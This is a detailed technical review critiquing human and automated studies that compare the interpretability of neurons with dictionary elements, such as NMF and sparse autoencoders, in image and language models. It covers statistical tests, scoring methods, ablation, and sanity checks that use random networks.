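A standard test for a difference between two correlations converts each correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√77 for 80 units. For the first pair, the converted values are 0.365 and 0.090, a difference of 0.275 with a standard error of √(2/77) = 0.161, so z = 1.71 and p = 0.09. For the second pair, z = 0.96 and p = 0.34. Neither difference is significant.

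The calculation treats the two sets of 80 units as unrelated, although every element has a partner neuron. If partners tend to have similar scores, accounting for the pairing should make the test more sensitive. If the correlation between partners were 0.3, z would rise to about 2.0 for the first pair, which is borderline, and 1.1 for the second, which clearly fails to show a difference.

The older analysis, from the 2024 version, is better here because the researchers put depth and basis into the same mixed model and tested directly whether the effect of one depends on the other. They found this dependence in all three of that version's experiments on ResNet50 (p = 0.03, p < 0.001 and p = 0.01, in order). It arises because estimated scores for dictionary elements rise with depth, meaning the elements become easier to read, while those for neurons stay almost flat.

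The claim about depth has decent support for ResNet50, though not from the correlations now offered for it. The three experiments used the same 80 neurons, so they are not independent confirmations. The meaning of the finding is also unclear, because deep layers sort images by class, and elements learned from them tend to collect photographs of one class. People find such photographs easy to match, and the label control is least able there to stop them from matching by class alone.

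### ResNet50 against VGG16

The most ambitious claim Colin and colleagues make in the 2026 version is that comparing networks by their neurons alone can hide real differences between them. ResNet50 classifies images more accurately than VGG16, but the two seem about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, scoring 76.2% and 77.1% in the label-matched experiment. When they are judged by dictionary elements, ResNet50 leads by 85.1% to 81.5%. If Colin and colleagues are right, the nine networks in the 2023 study might have scored about the same mainly because they were judged by their neurons.

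This reasoning again relies on comparing a significant difference with a non-significant one. The relevant quantity is how much the gap between the networks changes when the basis changes. ResNet50 leads by 3.6 points with elements and trails by 0.9 with neurons, so the gap changes by 4.5 points.

Each of the four scores has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. The margins of independent estimates combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 4.5-point effect has a margin of √(4 × 1.5²) = 3 points, or a standard error of about 1.5. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero, so on these figures the effect looks real.

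But these intervals ignore variation between units. In both ResNet50 experiments, accounting for that variation roughly halved z. If the same holds here, the standard error is about 3 points and the interval runs from roughly −2 to 11 points, which includes zero. This correction is rough, and a mixed model fitted to both networks' data would settle the question.

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The advantage of elements over neurons differs by 4.5 points between ResNet50 and VGG16, but it differs by almost as much, 4.2 points, between the two experiments on ResNet50. The researchers tested the 4.2-point difference and found it not significant. If VGG16 is compared with the ResNet50 scores from Experiment I, without the label control, the 4.5-point difference falls to 0.3, because ResNet50 then scores 2.0 points higher than VGG16 with elements and 1.7 points higher with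 neurons.

### Axis-alignment and superposition

Colin and colleagues explain the difference between the networks by how far their dictionary elements lie from single neurons. Hoyer's index, which is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for an even spread across neurons, averages 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. They suggest that the more a network's patterns are spread over several neurons, the less people can learn from its individual neurons and the more a dictionary can add.

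Both scores indicate elements spread across many neurons. In a layer of several hundred neurons, an element with equal weight on about 37% of them and none on the rest scores about 0.40, and one with equal weight on about 32% scores about 0.45. Even a vector of random positive weights can score around 0.3 if the weights follow an exponential distribution, with many small weights and a few large ones. The two networks' scores are closer to each other than either is to the score of a neuron-like element.

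Low axis-alignment does not by itself establish superposition, which requires more features than neurons. In the text of the revised paper, the researchers state that ResNet50 "exhibits more superposition than VGG16", but in the abstract of the journal version they call ResNet50's representations "potentially more superposed". The more careful wording is right because they did not count the features.

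Features that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes would also give a low index. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two other ways neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. The network may not represent its features as directions, or it may use compositional representations that don't break down into separate features. In either case, a dictionary of directions would assume a structure the network doesn't have, and the spread of its weights would be hard to interpret.

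Two networks are too few to test the explanation properly. ResNet50 and VGG16 differ in depth, width, accuracy and architecture, and in a sample of two, each difference is perfectly correlated with every other. Ten elements may also suit one network's layers better than the other's.

### Which units the network relies on

Both versions report tests of whether the units matter to the network's decisions, and the results differ for ResNet50. In *Local vs distributed representations*, the researchers set one unit to zero, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how far the score for the image's class fell. They averaged the fall over the 300 images that activated the unit most. Removing a dictionary element lowered the score significantly more than removing a neuron in every block of layers except the first, and the difference grew with depth. They concluded that the network relies more on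 the dictionary features than on individual neurons.

The 2026 version uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a unit changes very slightly. By this measure, dictionary elements and neurons in ResNet50 do not differ. The abstract no longer includes the claim that networks rely more on dictionary elements than on neurons.

A small example shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with activation 3, and the score for a class is the sum of the first two activations, or 6. A dictionary element weights all four neurons equally, with direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and coefficient 6.

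| Unit | Effect of a small change, per unit of length | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dictionary element | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 6 |

The output is equally sensitive to both, but removing the element removes the whole activation vector, while removing the neuron removes only one of its four numbers. The study also chose elements that were dominant in a neuron's top images, so their coefficients were large by selection. We would expect a bigger deletion to lower the score more. The older result therefore does not show that the output is more sensitive to the dictionary's axes than to neurons. The newer result gives no reason to think that people who study elements are studying something that affects the output less than neurons do.

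### What a dictionary fitted to 300 images can show

This study used 80 small dictionaries per network, each fitted to one neuron's top images, and nobody tried to combine them into a description of a layer. Researchers who talk about replacing neurons with a dictionary usually mean a single dictionary that describes a layer on any input.

The experiment also selected neurons and elements differently. The neurons were a sample meant to represent the network, including both clear and unclear ones. Each element was the most frequent of ten, and participants never saw the other nine. Those might be less clear, and anyone using such a dictionary to understand a layer would have to interpret them too. If the most frequent element tends to be the clearest, the experiment compares average neurons with better-than-average elements. The 81% result under the alternative selection rule suggests that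 the choice of element matters.

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the study to find out whether neurons mix several patterns, and small dictionaries make sense for that purpose. They can claim that a neuron's top images often contain a group that people find more coherent than the whole set. This is good evidence against interpreting a neuron from its top images alone, but weaker evidence about what someone would find by examining a random element of a dictionary with thousands of elements, trained on a full layer.

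### Similar images are easier to match

The comparison has a deeper problem that the label control does not address. The nine images that illustrate a neuron need only activate that one neuron strongly, while the nine that illustrate an element have high values on a combination of many neurons. Photographs that produce similar activations across many neurons usually look alike, so grouping similar pictures may be enough to raise the score.

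In a hypothetical layer with three neurons, neuron 1 has the same activation, 1, for each of four photographs. The other two neurons respond to sand and to leaves.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 (sand) | Neuron 3 (leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach at noon | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Beach at dusk | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Pine forest | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Oak forest | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The top images of neuron 1 are two beaches and two forests, and a participant would struggle to see a pattern in them. NMF with two elements gives approximately (0.22, 1, 0) and (0.22, 0, 1). The top images are both beaches for one element and both forests for the other, so everyone can now see the pattern. But the elements are nearly the same as neurons 2 and 3, and they reveal hardly anything about what neuron 1 responds to. It might be detecting a horizon, or it might not be detecting anything in particular.

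In a case like this, dictionary learning has found what else was in the pictures rather than separated two meanings of neuron 1. The participants' score would still rise, and by the study's definition of interpretability it should, because beaches are a more coherent set than beaches and forests. Giving people 300 random photographs sorted into ten piles could produce a similar rise. The experiments had no such condition, so they cannot separate the benefit of finding the network's features from the benefit of sorting the pictures.

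There are other possible explanations besides elements that mean nothing to the network, and the sand and leaves neurons in the example are real. A pattern across many neurons in a trained network probably reflects something the network learned. But the experiment does not show this, so it remains an assumption.

### How large a guessing advantage would it take?

In the later control experiment, people who had to answer by elimination scored 60.0% on ResNet50's neurons. Nobody has measured this baseline for dictionary elements or for the exact images used in this study.

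We can still calculate how much the baselines would have to differ to account for the whole difference in scores between neurons and dictionary elements. If the 60% baseline applies to the neurons in Experiment I, a score of 78.8% means that people solved (78.8 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 47% of the trials by understanding the unit. With the same baseline, they solved 59% of the trials for dictionary elements this way. These percentages would be equal only if the baseline for elements were about 69%, nine points higher than for neurons.

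A nine-point difference in baselines would be large, but the baselines for ResNet50 and a vision transformer differed by more than six points, so a smaller difference could plausibly explain part of the advantage. In Experiment II, the baselines would have to differ by about 15 points for elimination alone to explain the result, which makes it a poor explanation. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if many images have a coefficient of exactly zero on an element and the weakly activating references have nothing in common that a participant could use.

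### Synthetic images and the 2024 experiment

The third experiment in the 2024 version again used ResNet50, but replaced four of the photographs on each side of the screen with synthetic images made by a method called MACO. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. MACO keeps the strengths fixed at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the positions until the unit responds strongly. This avoids the fine-grained noise that simpler methods often produce.

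Overall, participants did significantly worse with the mixed images than in Experiment II, on which the researchers had based this one. They scored 80.0% for elements and 74.1% for neurons, compared with 85.1% and 76.2% in Experiment II. Scores fell most for neurons in the deepest block, to 68.3%, which was 18.9 points below the elements. The researchers could not explain the decline but suggested that the mixed images may have overloaded participants. Elements still scored higher than neurons, so their advantage does not seem to depend on showing people only photographs. The 2026 version replaces this experiment with the one on VGG16.

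The 2024 version also described the scores more cautiously, as a measure of how ambiguous a unit's images are and a practical substitute for harder tests of understanding. The 2026 version defines a higher score as higher interpretability. Participants did the same task in both cases, so the older description is the better guide to whether dictionary elements help people understand what a network is doing.

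### Beyond two convolutional networks

The results cover 160 neurons in two convolutional image classifiers. In their later study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues describe 80 units per model as a small fraction of the thousands that a typical network encodes. The design isn't specific to convolutional networks, but NMF needs non-negative activations, so extending the comparison to transformers would also mean changing the dictionary method.

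One other human comparison of bases in an image model avoids some of these problems. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components. Principal components are perpendicular directions chosen so that the first captures as much as possible of the variation in a layer's activations, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In a user study, people found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons. The components describe the whole layer rather than the top images of one neuron, and the researchers selected units by importance in both bases.

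Dey and colleagues also deleted neurons or principal components from AlexNet one after another, starting with those of highest variance. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they deleted components. As with the ablations in ResNet50, part of this difference follows from the method. Principal components are constructed to hold as much variation as possible, so deleting them removes more of the activation vector.

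The user study independently supports the view that neurons are not the easiest axes for people to read, but it fits less well with the usual reason for preferring dictionaries, which is that they undo superposition. A layer with 256 neurons has at most 256 principal components, all perpendicular, so they cannot give each feature its own direction when there are more features than neurons. Principal components also aren't chosen to be sparse. If people still find them clearer than neurons, a basis can do better in a human study without undoing superposition. Axes that follow the main ways images differ may be enough, as one would also expect if much of the advantage in ResNet50 and VGG16 came from grouping similar photographs.

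## Comparisons in language models and by automated judges

Researchers compared neurons with dictionary elements in language models before anyone ran the forced-choice comparison in image models. They used far fewer human judges, however, and relied on other language models for most of the judging.

### One rater and 162 units

The best-known human ratings come from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 elements on the activations of a transformer's single layer of 512 neurons, so both kinds of unit came from the same place in the network. They left out 460 elements that never or almost never activated.

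Adam Jermyn, a co-author, did all the rating without knowing which units were neurons. He had also written the scoring rubric with a colleague. The blinding was probably incomplete, because an expert who sees a unit respond to several unrelated things can guess that it is a neuron.

Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid judging units by their top examples alone, so they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. If a unit's strongest activation is 11, texts that activate it between 3 and 4 are as likely to appear as texts that activate it between 10 and 11. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units, or two to three per unit. The published total combines neurons and elements.

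For each unit, Jermyn formed a hypothesis from the texts that activated it and the words it makes more likely to come next, then scored the unit.

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 0 to 3 |
| Fit with the highlighted words in the interval | 0 to 5 |
| Fit with the unit's effect on the next word | 0 to 3 |
| If some effects did not fit, whether they clearly differed in size from those that did | 0 or 1 |
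| Specificity of the hypothesis | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its effects cannot also earn the extra point for misfits. The median score was 12 for dictionary elements and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about the unit.

This gap looks far larger than the four to nine percentage points in Colin and colleagues' experiments, but the tasks are very different. One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A participant in a forced-choice task could get many trials right for such a neuron by matching a query to one of these four patterns, whereas Jermyn needed a single explanation that also held at moderate activation strengths and fitted the neuron's effects. The networks differ too, so the ratings do not show that neurons are harder to interpret in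 language models than in image models.

A second rater might have been stricter or more lenient, but that difference is unlikely to have turned 0 into 12. A rater from outside the project, with no expectations about the result, might have found patterns in more of the neurons, and this is harder to rule out.

### Writing a description and testing it

Rating by hand was too slow for thousands of units, so Bricken and colleagues also adapted an automated method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier in 2023.

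1. Collect 49 short examples for a unit. Ten come from the top of its activation range, 24 from the rest of the range and five from random text. The other ten contain the words that activate the unit most, but in different contexts.
2. Show a language model (here Claude 2) these examples, with each activation rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. The model also sees which words the unit makes more or less likely to come next. It writes a short description without listing specific words.
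3. Start a new conversation and give the model only the description and 60 new examples. Each has nine tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts an activation for every token, 540 in all.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Suppose the actual activations on five tokens are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the model predicts 0, 2, 1, 5 and 8. The model swaps the order of the second and third tokens but ranks the others correctly. If d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation depends only on order, so predicting too low throughout does not in itself reduce it.

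Using descriptions of each unit, Claude predicted activations significantly better for dictionary elements than for neurons. It also used the descriptions to judge whether a unit makes a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for elements and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scores depend on the mix of test examples, however. Half of the 60 examples came from across the unit's activation range, although most elements are active on fewer than one token in a thousand. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how often they occur in real text, many elements' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

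Weighting lowers the scores of rare elements because false alarms can outnumber correct predictions. If an element is active on 100 of a million tokens, a description that catches all 100 but wrongly includes one in a thousand of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its positive predictions are right. Bricken and colleagues preferred the unweighted scores because weighting also rewards a judge for almost always predicting zero. But someone using a description to predict when a unit will be active in ordinary text will face those false alarms.

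### The same comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the automated comparison on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using 100 random elements from a dictionary of about a million and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations, and its predictions were significantly better on average for the elements. It also rated how well the activating texts matched each description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the elements again scored higher.

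The researchers themselves then inspected a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 elements. They judged the neurons significantly less interpretable because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They mention no blinding or scoring for this inspection, so it is weaker evidence than Jermyn's ratings.

The two sets of units also came from different parts of the model. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary on the residual stream halfway through the network, while the neurons were in the multilayer perceptrons. This suited one of their aims, to test whether the dictionary had merely rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. It had not, since for 82% of the elements they checked, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

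The difference in location is a problem for comparing bases, though. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers and may contain patterns that are already easier to describe. The one-layer study avoids this problem because its dictionary describes the same neurons it is compared with.

### How reliable are description scores?

A low score can mean that the unit has no clear pattern. It can also mean that the model missed the pattern, described it badly, or misapplied a good description. Researchers have tried to make the process cheaper and more robust. EleutherAI, a research group, uses a test called detection, in which a model reads a description and picks the passages that should activate the unit. In another test, fuzzing, the model decides whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones that should activate the unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of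 Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions another approach, in which a model writes new texts from the description and the researcher checks whether they activate the unit.

Rerunning an automated score gives nearly the same number. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one dictionary five times and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of about 0.016 between two single runs is meaningful. But the score could not reliably separate four similar kinds of dictionary, because retraining a dictionary changed the score about as much as switching to another kind. Chanin tested some other measures on artificial data with known true features, but could not test description scores this way because artificial features have no associated words to describe.

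The difference between neurons and dictionary elements may be much larger than the difference between similar dictionaries, in which case this noise would not matter much. Whether a high score means a good description matters more. In a fall 2025 project, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 38% of automated descriptions failed, for example because they were factually wrong or hard for people to read. They built an AI agent that could run experiments and revise its descriptions, but it scored no better than the simple method. They wondered whether the agent was too weak or whether the scores had a ceiling that hid any improvement.

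### Finding the intruder

People can often see that something doesn't belong in a group without being able to say what the rest have in common. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses this to test units without descriptions. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the passages activate the unit, and the activating tokens are highlighted. The intruder activates other units but not this one, and has about as many tokens highlighted at random. If four passages highlight "simmer", "roast", "fry" and "bake" and the fifth highlights "platform" in a sentence about trains, the intruder is obvious. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

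All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the unit's activation distribution, so the test also works for weak activations. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves, on 56 elements from dictionaries trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder in 65% of trials overall and in 78% of trials with the strongest activations. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in (65 − 20)/80 = 56% of all trials. They scored over 80% on a third of the elements and under 30% on one in seven.

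Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores for the 56 elements correlated with the human scores at 0.84. On a smaller set of 40 elements, the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. With only 40 elements, the 95% interval is about 0.77 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.87 and about 0.48 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.69. Claude may therefore agree with people as well as they agree with each other, or clearly less well.

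Other automated methods agreed less closely with the human scores.

| Method | What the judge does | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | finds the passage that doesn't belong | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | checks highlighted tokens against a description | 0.69 |
| Detection | checks whole passages against a description | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | measures how similar the passages are, using a small text model | 0.48 |

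Intruder detection had an advantage here because the people were doing the same task. If they had done detection or fuzzing instead, their scores might have matched those methods better.

Paulo and Belrose also used the task to check whether an element's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five passages activated the element, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation distribution. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, identified a very weakly activating intruder among very strongly activating passages 51% of the time. If most elements switched on for one concept, it should have scored close to the 20% expected by chance. The meaning of dictionary elements therefore seems to change along the activation range, as Oikarinen and Weng found for neurons in an image network.

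Paulo and Belrose did not test neurons, and their task would have to be changed to do so. In Bricken and colleagues' model, an average neuron was active on 46% of the tokens in random examples. Almost every passage of 32 tokens would activate such a neuron, so few passages could serve as intruders. Researchers would have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive, and a higher threshold would probably make the neurons look more interpretable.

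### Five medical experts, but no neurons

None of these language-model studies had several people rate both neurons and dictionary elements. The closest later work appears to be a test with medical experts by Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. Five experts read a description of an element and a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the passage was to activate the element. The experts' averaged ratings classified 27 of 30 passages correctly.

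The researchers drew the 30 elements from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical elements. The experts did not rate any of the original vector's coordinates. Bouchacourt and Brison compared those coordinates with the dictionary elements, and the elements scored higher on every dataset, but a language model assigned the scores.

### Similarity as a judge of images

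Human studies of image units are also expensive. The 2023 forced-choice study cost about $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released the participants' responses so that others could build automated judges and perhaps train networks to score well with those judges.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* uses these data to test a simple judge. The judge uses a measure of visual similarity to compare both query images with the nine strongly activating references, then picks the query that is closer to its nearest reference. It predicted people's choices moderately well for the early layers of ResNet-50 (AUC up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but worse for later layers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also worked on automating the forced-choice task in *Measuring mechanistic interpretability at scale without humans* (2024).

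The earlier study compared bases only in an early layer of another ResNet-50 because the match was poor in later layers. It scored each unit by the average similarity of its top five images. Directions found by K-means scored higher than neurons, even when there were 256 of each. In an automated forced-choice task, the directions' advantage was largest when the judge compared average colours and smallest when it compared object categories.

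This comparison may favour K-means for the same reason that Colin and colleagues' experiments may favour NMF. Both methods tend to group images that look alike, and a judge that measures similarity gives high scores to such groups whether or not the network uses the directions.

### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* proposes a score that uses all images instead of only the top ones. For every pair of images, a separate network, DINOv2, supplies a similarity s. The pair's weight r is the product of the unit's activations on the two images, after rescaling so that the unit's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. The MonoSemanticity score is the weighted average similarity, Σrs/Σr. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of Σr. An element active on 50 of 50,000 images could then score at most about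 one in a million, yet the reported scores go up to 1.)

To check the score against people, the researchers showed 71 online workers pairs of image sets, each with the 16 images that most activated one unit. The workers had to say which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, hardly better than chance, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The appendix lists 100% for those most distant pairs.)

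This study validates a score and does not use human judgments to compare neurons with dictionary elements. Its units included both, but the researchers report only how often people agreed with the score, not how often they preferred an element to a neuron. They also selected pairs to cover all sizes of score difference, so the sample does not represent typical neurons or elements. People judged similarity, which is also what the score measures, so their answers do not show whether they could recognise a unit's pattern in a new image.

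The score is also a poor way to compare neurons with dictionary elements, because it depends heavily on how often a unit is inactive. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from −4 to 4 and is close to 0 for most of 50,000 images. Rescaling turns 0 into 0.5, so a pair of ordinary images has a weight of 0.25, while a pair at the maximum activation has a weight of 1. There are about 1.25 billion pairs of ordinary images, but only 4,950 pairs among the top 100 images. Even if those 100 images all showed koalas, their pairs would make up less than 0.002% of the total weight.

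Such a neuron's score is close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever its top images show. The published results fit this explanation. In every layer of the image network CLIP that the researchers tested, the neurons averaged 0.0135, and the best and worst neurons both rounded to 0.01. A person looking at the neurons' top images might well have found some neurons clearer than others.

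These "neurons" are also a weak opponent. Most are coordinates of CLIP's residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

The paper's main table compares only the highest-scoring unit of each kind. This favours wide dictionaries, which have more candidates. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 units would average 0.91 and the best of 640 would average 0.998, although the units in the larger set are no better on average. For CLIP's last layer and one type of SAE, the gap between the best and average scores widens as the dictionary grows.

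| | Neurons | SAE, same width | 4 times as wide | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unit | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average unit | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The widest dictionary has a perfect best score but the lowest average of the four. Its worst score is −0.12, compared with 0.01 for the SAE that is as wide as the layer. Its best and worst scores may both come from elements that are active on very few images. For example, an element that responds to only two photographs would score close to 1 if they were nearly identical.

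The number of candidates cannot explain the whole difference from neurons, since the SAE with the same width as the layer has no extra candidates and about 90% of its elements still score above the neurons. Another check replaced DINOv2 with a version of CLIP as the source of similarities. The averages became 0.48 for neurons and 0.59 for elements of the same-width SAE. Random images already have a similarity of about 0.48 by this measure, which makes the relative gap look much smaller than with DINOv2. With CLIP, the elements' lead is 21% of the distance from the neurons' score to a perfect 1, compared with 15% with DINOv2.

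### What automated judges can replace

Automated judges are most useful where a human study would need too many trials. They can score every element of a dictionary instead of one in ten, and repeat the test for different dictionary sizes, random seeds and ways of selecting units. In Colin and colleagues' first experiment, choosing elements by a different rule removed about half of their advantage, and a judge could easily check dozens of such rules. It could also identify the units most worth testing with people.

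An automated judge can replace people in measuring the gap between neurons and dictionary elements only if someone has first checked it against people on both. Suppose people score three elements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and three neurons 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, while a judge gives the elements 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the neurons 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The judge correlates perfectly with people within each group, but it triples the gap between the groups from 0.1 to 0.3. A high correlation on elements alone, like the one for intruder detection, cannot rule out this error. The human data from the 2023 forced-choice study cover only neurons. Jermyn's ratings cover both kinds of unit, but they come from one person and a very small model.

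Researchers also have to repeat the check when they change the judge, because a stronger judge could raise scores without the units becoming any clearer to people. In 2025, the human raters were mostly better than the language models at finding intruders, which suggests that those models were not relying on patterns too obscure for people. Today's models are far more capable and may solve trials that people fail. They can also process many programming languages and writing systems, so a unit for fragments of Tamil characters could be easy for a model to interpret but meaningless to most online participants.

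Bricken and colleagues found that units from a network with shuffled weights had a higher median automated score than units from the trained network, so a high score does not require a trained network. Jermyn rated the trained network's units higher, partly because the rubric also gave points for a unit's effects on the next word.

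## Whether a readable unit is one the model uses

Units from a network with shuffled weights can score well for interpretability, so a good score doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Coherent top examples show only that people can see what the inputs that most activate the unit have in common. Dictionary elements raise a further doubt, because an algorithm outside the network calculates their coefficients from the activations. A coefficient could sort inputs neatly along a direction to which no later layer responds, whereas the network does calculate a neuron's activation and pass it on, even if later layers give it little weight.

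### Removing a unit or nudging it

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers often use zero, but zero can be an unusual value for a unit. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every text, it carries no information about the text, yet setting it to 0 may give later layers inputs unlike any in training and degrade the output. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset, which is 5 for this neuron, so the output stays the same.

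A method that takes less computation uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all units, whereas ablation needs a new run for each unit. But the estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a unit has an activation h of 3, and consider three ways a score could depend on it.

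| How the score depends on h | Activation × gradient | Fall in the score when h becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It equals 2h | 6 | 6 |
| It equals h up to 1, then stays at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It stays at 0 until h reaches 2, then equals h − 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the gradient misses a unit that matters, and in the third it overstates the unit's importance by a factor of three. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient as the activation rises from 0 to 3. Multiplying that average by 3 gives the right-hand column in every row, but the method requires many backward passes.

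None of these methods works well when units can substitute for each other. Suppose the score is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either unit leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are 0, so each unit looks useless even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

Ablation is also biased when the units differ in size, which is why it favoured dictionary elements over neurons in ResNet50 while gradients did not.

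### Networks with random weights

To find out how much a readability score owes to learning, one can run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

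- the trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- the trained model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the original word embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise instead of word embeddings, so that the same word never enters as the same vector twice

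The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 described 100 elements from each dictionary and took the fuzzing test with highlighted tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. The dictionaries also rebuilt the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well by several measures.

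A random network can produce readable elements because it still treats its input consistently. Whenever "Tuesday" appears in the input, nearly the same vector enters the residual stream, and random layers may distort that vector without erasing it. A dictionary can then have an element for "Tuesday", and a judge will find the description "the word Tuesday" easy to apply.

Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each element's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomised networks, elements at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent topics or meanings as well as words. The dictionaries therefore differed in a way that the fuzzing score does not measure.

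This means that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. It doesn't mean that the elements of a trained model are empty, and Heap and colleagues write that some of them clearly arise from learned computation. They also supply a defence of the dictionaries. Preserving the sparse structure of the input is a simple kind of computation, so a dictionary of single-word elements may be a correct description of a random network. And they cite earlier work on transformers that model chess games, where sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not tied to one rare token, so a random network can't pass it through ready-made. (They cite Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model as another case where automated scores separated trained from random, although Bricken and colleagues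 reported a higher median for the shuffled weights.)

The control cannot test measures of use, because a random network already predicts the next word so badly that an ablation cannot make its predictions meaningfully worse. Testing these measures requires a trained network.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. Their main experiments used the residual stream halfway through Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, and dictionaries of 73,728 elements. They built three weakened versions by restricting either the encoder, which determines what activates each element, or the decoder, which holds the directions.

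1. With a frozen decoder, every direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
2. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
3. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates an element stay random. The dictionary learns only a threshold for each element and the decoder.

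If good scores come from learned directions and learned activation patterns, these constraints should do a lot of damage. They did little.

| Test | Trained dictionary | Constrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations that it rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: detecting attributes such as sentiment from a few elements | 0.72 | 0.69 |
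| Causal editing: changing one fact in the model's answers without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing result is the most awkward of these for dictionaries, because editing seems to test whether the network uses the directions. A successful edit shows that the network responds to a particular change in its activation vector. But with tens of thousands of directions to combine, a researcher can probably produce that change from random directions too. The edit then works even though the network doesn't compute with any of the individual directions.

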